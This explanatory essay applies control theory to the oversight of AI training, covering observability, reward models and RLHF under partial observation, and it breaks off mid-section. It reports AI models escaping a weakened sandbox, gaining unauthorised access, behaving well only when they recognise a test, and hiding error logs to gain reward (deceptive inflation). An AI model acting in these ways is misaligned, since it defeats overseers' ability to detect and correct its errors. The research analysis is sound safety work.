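# Oversight of AI training when the error signal cannot be observed

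## Feedback, advance planning and how AI is trained

Oversight of AI training means checking how an AI system behaves while developers are building it, and changing the system when it behaves badly. Modern AI systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so developers rarely know in advance exactly what a round of training will produce and have to test the system to find out. If a chatbot insults people in tests, its developers can train it further to make polite answers more likely, and then test it again. This method depends on somebody noticing the insults.

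Sometimes nobody notices an error for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests of their hacking skill. The test instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on July 30. That search missed some transcripts, and a fourth case, from January 2026, was not identified until August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. For about seven months, the January case could not prompt any correction because no one had identified it.

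In these cases the logs contained the evidence, and a better search could find it. Other misbehaviour might leave no record, or one that a human reader would mistake for good work. Developers can then look for another measurement that reveals the error, or try to predict the error before training and design the training to prevent it. It is hard to know how far better measurement can go, and whether safety must at some point depend on prediction. Engineers have faced simpler versions of this question with boilers, aircraft and cars, and their vocabulary makes it easier to state precisely.

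### Controlling a heated room

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to make a changing system do what somebody wants. When people want a room kept at 20 degrees, the room is the *system* and 20 degrees is the *target*. A thermometer is the *sensor*, and a heater is the *actuator*, the part that can change the temperature. The *controller* is whoever or whatever decides how high to set the heater. An open window is a *disturbance*, an influence on the room that the controller doesn't set. The *error* is the gap between the target and the actual temperature. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) writes it as e = r − y, where r is the target and y is the system's output, here the temperature.

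Let u be the heater setting, measured as the temperature the room would settle at with the window shut, and let d be the number of degrees an open window takes away. Then y = u − d.

*Open-loop control* means choosing the settings in advance without measuring the result. Suppose the occupants of a room set the heater to a fixed output that keeps the room at 20 degrees with the window shut, then leave. If someone opens the window and this lowers the temperature by 5 degrees, the room drops to 15 and stays there, because the heater doesn't respond to the room's temperature.

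*Closed-loop control*, or feedback, means measuring the result and acting on the measured error. The simplest version adds heat in proportion to the error e, so that u = 20 + ke for some number k. Substituting this into the equation for the room gives e = 5/(1 + k). With k = 4 the room settles at 19 degrees. It never reaches 20, because the open window makes extra heat necessary and the controller adds none when the error is zero.

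The controller can remove the lasting error by continuing to raise the heater setting for as long as the thermometer reads low, which engineers call integral control. Suppose it waits for the room to settle, raises the setting by half of the remaining error, and repeats. The temperature goes from 15 to 17.5, then 18.75, then about 19.4, and approaches 20 as the heater setting climbs to 25. Åström and Murray note that integral control leaves no lasting error provided that the system settles. The rule uses no information about the window, so it would work just as well against an open door or a weak heater, as long as the thermometer is accurate.

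The main attraction of feedback is that it works without exact knowledge of the disturbances or of the system being controlled. The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* gives the example of a car's cruise control. If the throttle is fixed in advance for 65 miles an hour, a 1% uphill grade slows the car to 60. With strong proportional feedback, the same hill slows the car by only about 0.05 miles an hour, though the car runs slightly slow (about 64.4) even on the flat. If the engine responds 10% less to the throttle than the designer believed, the car with the fixed throttle runs 10% slow, while the speed of the car with feedback changes by about 0.1%.

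Feedback also has drawbacks, one of which is that it can only respond to an error that has already happened. It can also overcorrect and make the system unstable, which Åström and Murray consider its main drawback. In the heated room, if the controller corrects by a fraction g of the error at each step, the next error is (1 − g) times the last one. If g is 0.5, the error halves at each step. If g is 2.5, the room goes from 15 degrees to 27.5, then to 8.75, and the swings keep growing.

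*Feedforward control* means predicting or measuring a disturbance and compensating before it causes an error. The occupants fit a switch to the window frame, and when the window opens, the switch immediately turns the heater up by the number of degrees they expect the room to lose. If they expect to lose 5 and do lose 5, the room stays at 20, which is impossible with feedback alone. If they expect to lose 3 but lose 5, the room falls to 18 and stays there. The switch measures whether the window is open, not the room's temperature, so a bad estimate of the heat loss goes uncorrected.

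Industry usually combines feedforward and feedback. *Feedforward and Ratio Control*, a set of teaching slides on chemical plants, assigns feedforward to the disturbances engineers can measure, and feedback to whatever error remains because of an inaccurate model or an unmeasured disturbance. In the room example, a feedforward guess of 3 degrees leaves only 2 for feedback to correct.

The slides also cover the case that matters most for AI, where feedback is not feasible because engineers sometimes cannot measure the controlled variable while the process is running. One worked example is a tank that blends two liquid streams. The controller cannot measure the composition of the mixture leaving the tank, but it can measure the composition of the main stream going in. It uses that measurement, the flow rate and the known composition of the other stream to calculate how much of the other stream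 to add to get the right blend. The method works because conservation of mass ties the inputs exactly to the output. With a worse model of the tank, the blend would be wrong and the controller would not correct it.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge set of adjustable numbers called *weights*. The weights determine what text the model produces in response to an input, and training changes them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two main stages.

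In *pretraining*, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples. With text, the model usually has to predict the next word or piece of a word. A training algorithm compares the prediction with what came next and adjusts the weights to make the right continuation slightly more likely. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but which developers have not yet trained to be an assistant.

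*Post-training* does that shaping. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller set of selected examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each is scored, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some scores come from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Others are based on human preferences, and the method is then called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the scores usually come from a *reward model*, a separate model trained to predict what people would prefer. Developers typically alternate between post-training and tests until the results meet their specification.

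The parts of the heated room carry over as follows.

| Part | Heated room | Language model in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | The room | The model, whose state is its weights |
| Target | 20 degrees | The behaviour that the developers want |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Evaluations, human ratings, reward scores |
| Actuator | Heater | Training updates to the weights |
| Disturbance | Open window | Flaws in the data, chance variation in the updates, situations unlike the training data |
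| Error | Degrees away from 20 | The gap between what the model does, or is disposed to do, and what the developers want |

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) writes this sort of mapping as equations. Each training step is wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − uₜ + ξₜ, where wₜ is the list of weights at step t, uₜ is the update and ξₜ is random noise from using only a small batch of the data for each update. The score for the model's behaviour is yₜ = cᵀwₜ + vₜ, a weighted sum of the model's weights plus measurement noise vₜ. The aim is to keep yₜ close to a target y*, such as a toxicity score under some limit.

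Perrier offers this as a toy model, and its least realistic ingredient is c, the known list of coefficients that converts weights into behaviour. Nobody has such a list for a real language model. The target also differs from a thermostat's. Twenty degrees is almost exactly what the occupants of the room want, whereas a low toxicity score is only a sign of what developers want, and a model can reach the target score while getting worse in some respect that the score leaves out. The error is the real gap between the model's behaviour or dispositions and what the developers want, and the *error signal* is the measurement of that gap used to correct the model. The two can differ greatly in AI training, though they hardly differ when a decent thermometer measures the temperature of a room.

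### Three loops

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF as a control loop in which the model is the system, human feedback is the signal and reinforcement learning is the controller. The description fits RLHF well enough, but it covers only part of what people mean when they say that AI developers rely on feedback. Developers also revise their methods from one training run to the next and correct systems already in use. People arguing about whether feedback "works" for AI can easily confuse these three kinds of feedback.

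The *training loop* operates inside a single run. The algorithm takes a score, changes the weights and repeats, without a person approving each update. An early experiment shows how such a loop can continue without people in it. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* describes a system, built with OpenAI, that learned simple video games and simulated robot movements. From time to time a person watched two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the one closer to the goal. Those choices trained a reward predictor, and the predictor's scores trained the system. People had to review only about 0.1% of the behaviour, and could spot and correct mistakes as they appeared.

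When the researchers stopped the human feedback early, the system kept training and reaching situations that no person had judged. The predictor scored some of these too highly. In one game, the system learned to hit a ball back and forth forever instead of winning or losing the point. The system still received feedback from the predictor at every step, but the loop was open with respect to what people wanted, because no one was correcting the predictor's scores.

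Questions about the training loop therefore include how well a reward model can stand in for human judgement and what happens when training optimises strongly for a flawed score. *Scalable oversight*, the search for ways to help people judge work they could not judge reliably alone, also mainly concerns the training loop, because better judgements would make better training scores.

The *revision loop* runs between training runs. Developers test a finished or partly finished model, decide what went wrong, and change the data, scoring or training environments before they train again. Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally, but wrote in the model's system card (the developer's published report of its tests) that the findings would inform the release of later models and their safeguards. The controller in this loop is a group of people, and one cycle can take months.

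Test results from 2026 are consistent with this loop working, but they don't establish that it does. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, which it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason alone, so we can't tell from the falling rate whether the model's dispositions have really changed. Anthropic accepts that the suspicion makes real-world behaviour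 harder to predict.

Most proposals for examining a model's internal computations instead of its answers aim to improve the measurements used in the revision loop. Developers could also use these measurements in the training loop, but that is riskier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that building AI systems to optimise a monitor's output may make the monitor less reliable.

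The *deployment loop* begins once people are using the system. The Singapore document uses "control" mostly for this stage, meaning monitoring a system after its development and intervening when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of oversight within this stage. In real-time oversight, a person halts or overrides a single output, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, developers watch results over many cases and eventually redesign or retrain the system. The radiologist's correction protects one patient but doesn't change the model's weights, so the system can make the same mistake again. Only systemic oversight changes the system itself, and when it leads to retraining, it feeds into the revision loop.

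Monitoring after release can find only the problems that the monitors are able to detect. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no long-horizon strategic deception or evasion of oversight. That is good news to the extent that the monitoring would have caught such behaviour. The problem of timing is also most acute in the deployment loop, since some errors take years to appear and others would do their damage before anyone could respond. All three loops share the separate problem that the available measurements may not reveal an error at all.

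Predicting what a training run will produce happens before the run, and corresponds to the switch on the window frame. A developer who expects certain data to teach a model bad habits can remove the data before the habits appear. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on such reasoning. It argues separately that known misalignment in the company's models is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely to exist. A misaligned model is one disposed to pursue aims that its developers did not intend and would reject. The report gives four arguments for the second claim, based on the company's assessment of the models themselves, experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, and the particular training that these models went through.

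Those three arguments are at least partly forecasts, but their evidence came from measuring other models. A developer can use feedback from past runs to better predict the next one, much as the occupants of the room could learn from a few cold evenings how much heat escapes through the window, but only if they had a thermometer on those evenings. If the tests of earlier models missed a kind of misalignment, a forecast based on those tests will probably miss it too.

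## What it means for an error to be unobservable

A thermometer can also be present but wrong. Suppose the one in the heated room reads 2 degrees high, and the controller uses integral control. The window is shut and the room is at its target of 20 degrees, but the thermometer reads 22, so the controller turns the heater down. If it corrects half the measured error each time, the room goes to 19, then 18.5, then 18.25, and settles at 18. The thermometer now reads 20 and the error signal is zero, but the true error is 2 degrees.

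A faster controller would only reach 18 sooner. Feedback does harm here, since the room would have stayed at 20 if the occupants had fixed the heater's output at the level for 20 and left. But if an open window takes away 5 degrees, feedback helps, because the room settles at 18 with it and falls to 15 without it. Feedback replaces a lasting error the size of the disturbance with one the size of the sensor's bias, so even a flawed sensor helps when its bias is smaller than the disturbance.

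*Diagnosing Feedback Control Problems*, a textbook page for technicians, recommends checking for a faulty sensor by comparing the controller's reading with a local gauge, or with how the process feels to the touch. Both checks use a measurement from outside the loop. The occupants need one too, because they can't work out the thermometer's bias from its readings and the heater setting. With a bias of b degrees, the thermometer reads u − d + b, where u is the heater setting and d is the heat lost through the window. The occupants know u, so they can subtract it to get b − d. If the result is 2, the thermometer may be reading 2 degrees high, or it may be accurate and sunshine may be adding 2 degrees. As long as b and d stay constant, more readings will give the same 2. An independent measurement of d would let the occupants calculate b.

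### Recovering what no sensor reads

A system is *observable* if someone with a correct model of it can work out its whole state from its measurements over time. Rudolf Kalman introduced the concept in 1960, according to the Rutgers lecture notes *Controllability and Observability*. Observability doesn't require a sensor for every quantity, because a quantity that isn't measured often affects one that is.

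Observability has an exact definition for linear systems. Let the state x be a list of n numbers that changes by the rule x(t+1) = Ax(t), and let the sensors read y(t) = Cx(t), where A and C are known matrices. *Advanced Control Systems* (Hogg, 2025) starts from pairs of indistinguishable states. Two starting states p and q are indistinguishable if they produce the same readings at every step, which means that C(p − q) = 0, CA(p − q) = 0, CA²(p − q) = 0 and so on. The system is observable if no two different states are indistinguishable. Known inputs, such as heater settings, don't affect this because they add the same amount to both sets of readings.

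To test this, engineers stack the rows of C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ into one matrix. The system is observable exactly when that matrix has rank n, meaning that the readings supply as many independent equations as there are unknowns. The stack can stop at CAⁿ⁻¹ because Aⁿ is always a linear combination of lower powers of A, so if two states produce the same first n readings, later readings will not distinguish them either.

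Take a system with two quantities. A visible flaw a shows up in tests, and a hidden flaw h doesn't. Half of the visible flaw survives each round of training, the hidden flaw adds to it, and h itself stays constant:

a(t+1) = 0.5a(t) + h(t), h(t+1) = h(t).

The tests read only a, so C is the row (1, 0) and CA is the row (0.5, 1). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the system is observable. Two readings are enough to determine h. If a is 4 and then 5, h at the first reading must have been 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3. If h had been zero, the second reading would have been 2.

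Without the coupling, a(t+1) = 0.5a(t). The rows become (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), and the rank drops to 1. The readings are 4, 2, 1, 0.5 whether h is zero or a thousand, so we can't determine h from any number of readings.

The successful calculation depends on knowing the number 0.5. If 60% of the visible flaw survives each round instead, the same two readings mean that h is 2.6. The rank test also shows only whether h can be calculated, not how precisely. If the hidden flaw adds 0.01h instead of h, the rank is still 2, but a mistake of 0.1 in the second reading shifts the estimate of h by 10. Hogg warns that solving for the state directly in this way is very sensitive to noise.

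A quantity can also be unobservable even though a sensor responds to it. Slides from LTH (2017), the engineering faculty of Lund University, describe two water tanks with identical dynamics and one sensor, which reads the difference between their states. The observability matrix has rank 1, and observing both states would require rank 2. The sensor reads zero whether both tanks are full or both are empty, and it stays at zero because they drain at the same rate. If one tank drained twice as fast as the other, the readings over time would distinguish full tanks from empty ones.

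Most purposes don't require the whole state. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (2022) covers how to recover a chosen target, z = Fx, when the full state cannot be recovered. The target is recoverable exactly when adding the rows of F to the stack of measurement rows leaves its rank unchanged, which means the target is already some combination of what the sensors provide. With the two identical tanks, the difference in level meets this condition, but the total amount of water does not. This weaker standard is the sensible one for AI, because overseers don't need a complete account of a model's state if they can recover the error.

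### Hidden errors that fade and hidden errors that grow

Some unobservable errors do no lasting harm. Suppose a hidden error shrinks by 10% in every round of training. After 20 rounds, about 12% of it is left, even though nobody measured or corrected it. If it instead grows by 10% a round, it reaches about 6.7 times its original size after 20 rounds. The readings look the same in both cases.

Control theorists call a system *detectable* if everything in it that does not die away by itself is observable. The Rutgers notes state the condition in terms of unstable modes, which are patterns of change that grow when left alone. Detectability is often enough for a controller, since it can ignore whatever fades.

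An argument that AI training is safe could show that the flaws overseers can't see tend to shrink as training goes on, instead of showing that overseers can see every flaw. Establishing that unseen flaws shrink requires theory or experiments on models where the flaw was visible. An error that stays constant is also a problem, because it will still be there when the developers release the model.

Language models are far from linear, so nobody can run the rank test on one, but the idea of indistinguishable states still applies. The choice of input doesn't affect which states the readings can distinguish in a linear system, but it can in a nonlinear one. This helps the overseer, because one well-chosen question may expose a flaw that a million ordinary questions would miss.

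### Five ways to miss an error in AI training

In the most literal case, an error is unobserved because the overseer lacks the information to detect it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when the human rater sees only part of what happened. In its main example, an AI assistant installs graphics software by running commands, and the rater judges the result from a log. The assistant can discard error messages, so the log may look clean even if the installation failed.

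Suppose the rater values a working installation at 1 and a failed one at −1, and believes that 80% of clean logs come from working installations. The rater then values a clean log at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and a log with an error message at −1, so the assistant gets 1.6 more reward for the same failure if it hides the message. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They prove, for a simplified model of the rater, that when RLHF settles on suboptimal behaviour, that behaviour involves deceptive inflation, effort spent only to make a good impression, or both.

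They also describe an exception, which they consider unrealistic. A rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaves, and reasoned perfectly, would know how often a failure has occurred when the log is clean, and so could give feedback that is correct on average without reading any logs. The rater would be using knowledge of the system in place of measurement, just as recovering h from a depended on knowing how the two were coupled.

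An overseer may instead have all the information and be *unable to judge it*. For example, a reviewer may see every line of a long program but miss a security flaw that only a few specialists would recognise. More skill, more time or better tools might help this reviewer, but fuller logs would not. Adding reviewers helps only if their mistakes are independent. If each of 25 reviewers independently has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if nearly everyone mistakes the flaw for good practice, adding reviewers makes a wrong majority verdict more likely.

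Sometimes the overseer learns of an error only later. If an AI system recommends a drug whose side effects take ten years to appear, the error is observable in a strict sense. But feedback is useful only if the evidence arrives while correction can still do some good. If an error grows by 10% a round and first shows up after 20 rounds, it is already 6.7 times its original size when the overseer can first correct it.

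Other errors would become visible *only through serious harm*. For example, developers may want to know whether a model would sabotage a power grid if it had the chance. Giving it the chance would answer the question but risk unacceptable harm. A safe simulation would show only how the model acts in the simulation, which may differ from how it would act with a real grid.

In the remaining case, the model behaves well only when watched. An overseer who had a complete transcript of every test and judged each one correctly and on time would still be wrong about how the model behaves elsewhere. To behave this way, the model must pick up some sign that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

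One error can belong to several of these cases, as when a model hides a flaw that its reviewers would not have understood anyway. Other errors belong to none of them, such as the unauthorised access that Anthropic's first search missed, which was observable all along.

### When the target is unknown

In all five cases, the overseers know what they want but can't tell whether they are getting it. In other cases, they may not know what they want, and without a target they can't calculate the error either. Control engineers normally start with a target, such as a temperature of 20 degrees, but people who oversee AI often have no such number. Suppose a grieving user asks a chatbot whether they could have prevented a death, and the honest answer is yes. A reviewer can read and understand the whole exchange, foresee its effects, and still not know what the chatbot should have said.

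That reviewer needs to think, or to talk to other people about what the chatbot is for, and no sensor would help. The two kinds of ignorance are easy to confuse because raters may hesitate or disagree in either case. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the raters would agree if they had every relevant fact, unlimited time and the necessary expertise. If they would, the problem is one of observation. Many real questions involve both kinds of ignorance. People who disagree about an AI system's economic advice may disagree about what the recommended policy would do, who ought to benefit, or both.

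Human feedback also gives a training process incomplete information about what people want. Lang and colleagues study raters who see only part of what happened. They find that even unlimited feedback and an exact description of the rater's beliefs determine the rater's values only up to a constant and a set of directions they call the *ambiguity*. The mathematics resembles that of the water tanks, with the rater's values as the hidden state and the ratings as the sensor readings.

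The rater with the clean logs valued a working installation at 1 and a hidden failure at −1, which made a clean log worth 0.6. For a second rater with the same beliefs, who values a working installation at 2 and a hidden failure at −5, a clean log is also worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6. The two raters would always give clean logs the same scores, even though the second minds hidden failures far more. A training process that can't distinguish between them can't determine how much risk of a hidden failure to accept. This ambiguity disappears in some situations, but in others it is large enough to allow arbitrarily bad results.

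### Two models that pass the same tests

Error here includes what a model is disposed to do as well as what it does. One could object that if two models behave identically in every test, it is unclear in what sense one could contain an error that the other lacks.

Suppose first that "every test" means every test that somebody ran. The models may still differ on some input that nobody tried. For example, one of them might write sound code for everybody except users at a particular company. That is a real difference in disposition, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. The error is unobservable with the existing tests, but a test that included the company's name would reveal it.

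Santos-Grueiro (2026) states this formally in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. Two hypotheses about a model's aims are indistinguishable under a set of tests if they imply the same probability distribution over results. Passing the tests therefore shows only that a model belongs to the class of models that would pass, which can include some that behave badly elsewhere. The proof assumes finite testing, behaviour as the only evidence, and models able to respond to signs of being tested. To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to make a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, comply when a prompt was explicitly marked as an evaluation and behave differently when the same purpose was only implied.

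Tests are still quite useful, as Santos-Grueiro acknowledges. If a model passes 3,000 tests drawn at random from the situations it will meet in use, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in a thousand of those situations. But this estimate depends on the tests being a random sample, and a model that always recognised a test would break that condition completely. A model that failed to recognise 1% of tests, and misbehaved in each of those, would have about a 95% chance of revealing the error within 300 tests. How observable the error is therefore depends on how well the model can distinguish tests from real use.

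Now suppose that the two models give the same answer to every possible input, including inputs that no tester could produce. As long as nobody changes them, they have the same behavioural errors, however much their internal workings differ. Someone might still prefer the model with better internal reasons, but that preference isn't about how the model will act.

Developers do change their models, though, and models that behave identically today may behave differently after more training. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that even unlimited input-output testing cannot certify how a model will behave after its weights are updated. A tendency to go wrong under further training is also a disposition, and it matters a great deal when further training is the only method of correction. To find it, overseers would have to look inside the model or test it again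 after the update.

### A model with a known read-out

Perrier's toy model of training is simple enough for the rank test. Its score is a known weighted sum cᵀw of the model's weights, plus noise. Apart from the updates and the noise, the weights stay the same from step to step, so A is the identity matrix and every row in the stack is cᵀ. The rank is therefore 1, however many weights the model has.

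With two weights and c = (1, 1), the weights (3, 1) and (1, 3) both score 4. The score is enough if the developers care only about the sum. If they also care about the difference between the weights, they can't determine it from the score, and updates based on the score won't correct it. Random errors in a direction that nobody measures or corrects accumulate in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so after 10,000 steps the typical drift is 100 times the noise in a single step. Perrier proposes estimating the weights from the scores with a Kalman filter, the standard method for inferring a state from noisy readings, and describes the resulting controller as jointly optimal. But even an optimal filter is limited to the information in its readings, and in this model its uncertainty about the unmeasured directions would grow without limit.

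Real developers don't need to estimate the weights, because they have them in a file. What they don't know is how the weights relate to the quantity that matters. Engineers usually have the opposite problem, since they know how the state of a plant relates to the quantity that matters but have trouble measuring the state. Assuming a known c gives developers the relationship they lack. That relationship is also unlikely to be a single list of coefficients, since the same weights produce different behaviour for different prompts.

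The cost function in Perrier's model has a similar difficulty. It penalises the distance between the current weights and an ideal set, w*, but anyone who had w* could load it into the model and would not need to train it.

Perrier anticipates the objection that language models are too large and too nonlinear for control theory, and replies that the field has tools designed for uncertain systems and that even approximate models can yield useful safety bounds. That is a fair answer where engineers can say roughly how wrong their model might be. Robust control, which Perrier recommends, keeps a system stable as long as the uncertainty stays within known limits. Nobody has such limits for the map from a language model's weights to the things people care about.

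Perrier hopes research on the internal workings of models will help supply better maps. In the meantime, developers mostly bypass the weights and train reward models on people's judgements of the results.

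## Reward models as estimates of human judgement

A reward model is usually a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. To build one, developers have a language model write two answers to each of many prompts and ask a person which answer in each pair is better. They then fit the reward model so that the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write high-scoring answers.

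### Turning choices into scores

The fitting step needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores s_A and s_B, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

This is the logistic function of the score difference. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that a rater chooses A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The formula allows for inconsistent raters, since B still has a 27% chance of being chosen in the first case.

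Fitting infers the scores from the choices. Each choice raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the probability of the opposite choice under the current scores. Suppose 100 people compare A and B, and 73 choose A. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the predicted probability of choosing A is about 0.73, so each choice of A pushes the scores apart by 0.27 units and each choice of B pushes them together by 0.73. The difference stays at 1 because 73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73. In practice, most pairs get only one or a few choices, and the network has to generalise from similar answers.

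Adding 100 to every score would change none of the probabilities, so choices can only determine scores up to a constant. This does no harm, because the constant doesn't affect which behaviour scores highest. Lang and colleagues start from an earlier theorem that if raters see everything that happened and choose according to the formula, unlimited comparisons determine how much they value every possible course of events, up to that constant. A system that maximised the fitted scores would then do exactly what the raters wanted.

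### Comparison with an engineer's estimator

An estimator such as the Kalman filter predicts the hidden state, calculates what the sensors should read if that prediction is right, and corrects the estimate when the actual reading differs. A reward model similarly estimates human judgement. Developers have the text of every answer but can't ask a person about each one, so they use the reward model to infer what the person would have said. They can check it by collecting new human choices and counting how many it predicts correctly.

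The comparison fails when the goal is to estimate the real error instead of the judgement. An engineer's estimator relies on a known relationship between the hidden quantity and the readings, usually from physics or from tests in which someone measured both. A reward model's training data contains only the judgements. If every rater mistakes an insecure program for a secure one, the best-fitting reward model will score the insecure program highly. It will also pass the check against new human choices, because the new raters make the same mistake. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the result as a gap between what is good and what people evaluate positively, which models can learn to exploit.

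Some reward models don't have this problem. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) considers systems that receive their true reward during training but not after deployment. Their designers can fit a reward model directly to examples of the true reward. The paper contrasts this with the harder task of inferring a reward from human preferences.

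Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, build an actual estimator into reward learning for settings where the system can't observe some of what matters, such as a user's goals or mood. Suppose two conversations end with the same message, "fine, thanks", but the earlier messages make it 90% likely that one user is satisfied and only 30% likely that the other is. If the reward is 1 for a satisfied user and 0 for a dissatisfied one, the expected rewards are 0.9 and 0.3, but a reward model given only the last message must score both conversations equally. They therefore use a Bayesian filter, which updates the probability of each hidden state after every observation, and fit the reward to those probabilities.

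The filter needs a model of how the hidden state changes and what observations it produces, and a learned model will be somewhat wrong. Zolnouri and Cayci bound the resulting error in the reward. One part of the bound shrinks as people supply more comparisons. Another comes from errors in the hidden-state model, which more comparisons don't reduce, and a third comes from a mathematical adjustment that keeps the fit stable. Their proof also requires the influence of past hidden states to fade fairly quickly, since otherwise small mistakes in the filter could build up over a long interaction.

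### When the rater sees only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues analyse the opposite arrangement, in which the AI system sees everything but the rater doesn't. Let s be a complete run of events and G(s) its true value to the rater. The rater sees only an observation o = O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s′|o), the probability that run s′ produced o. The rater values o at the belief-weighted average of G over the runs that might have produced it, and chooses between observations according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

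Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. It therefore credits a run with the value that the rater expects on seeing its observation:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′|O(s)) G(s′), summed over all runs s′.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The quality of a policy π is J(π), the average of G over the runs it produces, and its apparent quality is J_obs(π), the average of G_obs over the same runs. Lang and colleagues show that when comparisons are unlimited and events fully determine the observations, the policies that RLHF ranks highest are those with the highest J_obs.

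They then define two ways of getting a high J_obs without deserving it. The *overestimation error* of a run is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Compared with some reference policy, a policy shows

- *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is higher and its J_obs is higher;
- *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower and its J is lower.

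In the first case, the rater is too optimistic more often, which makes the policy look better. In the second, the policy corrects the rater's pessimism but sacrifices more than the rater would have wanted. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

The theorem applies when observations are deterministic. If a policy π\* maximises J but not J_obs, and a policy π′ maximises J_obs but not J, then π′ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π\*.

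For any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. Since π′ has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π\*, this difference is larger for π′, so π′ must have higher overestimation error or lower underestimation error than π\*. In the first case, π′ meets the definition of deceptive inflation because its J_obs is also higher, and in the second, it meets the definition of overjustification because its J is also lower.

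### A failed installation with a clean log

The full version of the software installation example has two stages. The assistant installs graphics drivers, and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts a further penalty, here set to 1. The totals are therefore 11 for a success, −4 for a logged failure and −5 for a hidden failure.

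A log that mentions only the drivers could mean that the assistant stopped there, which is worth 1, or that it hid a failure, which is worth −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. If the assistant hides errors, the rater sees a success worth 11 half the time and a drivers-only log worth −2 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. If it logs errors, the rater's average is 3.5. The true averages are 3 for hiding errors and 3.5 for logging them, so the assistant should log them.

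| Policy after installing the drivers | True value, 50% success | Apparent value, 50% success | True value, 10% success | Apparent value, 10% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the success rate is 50%, RLHF favours hiding errors, a behaviour called deceptive inflation. A more suspicious rater would prevent this only if they were more than five-sixths sure that a log with no errors meant a failure had been hidden.

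In the last two columns, CUDA installs only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a quiet log hides a failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, but stopping produces exactly the log that the rater distrusts. RLHF therefore leads to overjustification, favouring a logged attempt that will probably fail because it proves to the rater that the assistant hid nothing. A more trusting rater wouldn't help, since RLHF would then favour hiding errors. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no belief about quiet logs leads standard RLHF to the best policy. Hiding errors produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so it always looks better to the rater than stopping.

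Lang and colleagues confirmed both results by fitting reward models to the choices of a simulated rater. The example has only seven states, and the simulated rater calculates expected values correctly, which real people don't. The researchers regard this assumption as optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. The theorem is about policies that are optimal for the fitted scores, so it doesn't show how close a real training run will get to those policies. It also applies to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on people's choices without a separate reward model, so removing the reward model doesn't help if those choices are based on incomplete evidence.

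### Working back from what the rater believed

Part of the failure comes from a false assumption in the fitting step of RLHF, which treats a rater's choice between two logs as a choice between two complete runs. If developers knew what the rater believed on seeing each log, they could look for values of the complete runs that explain the choices when averaged over those beliefs.

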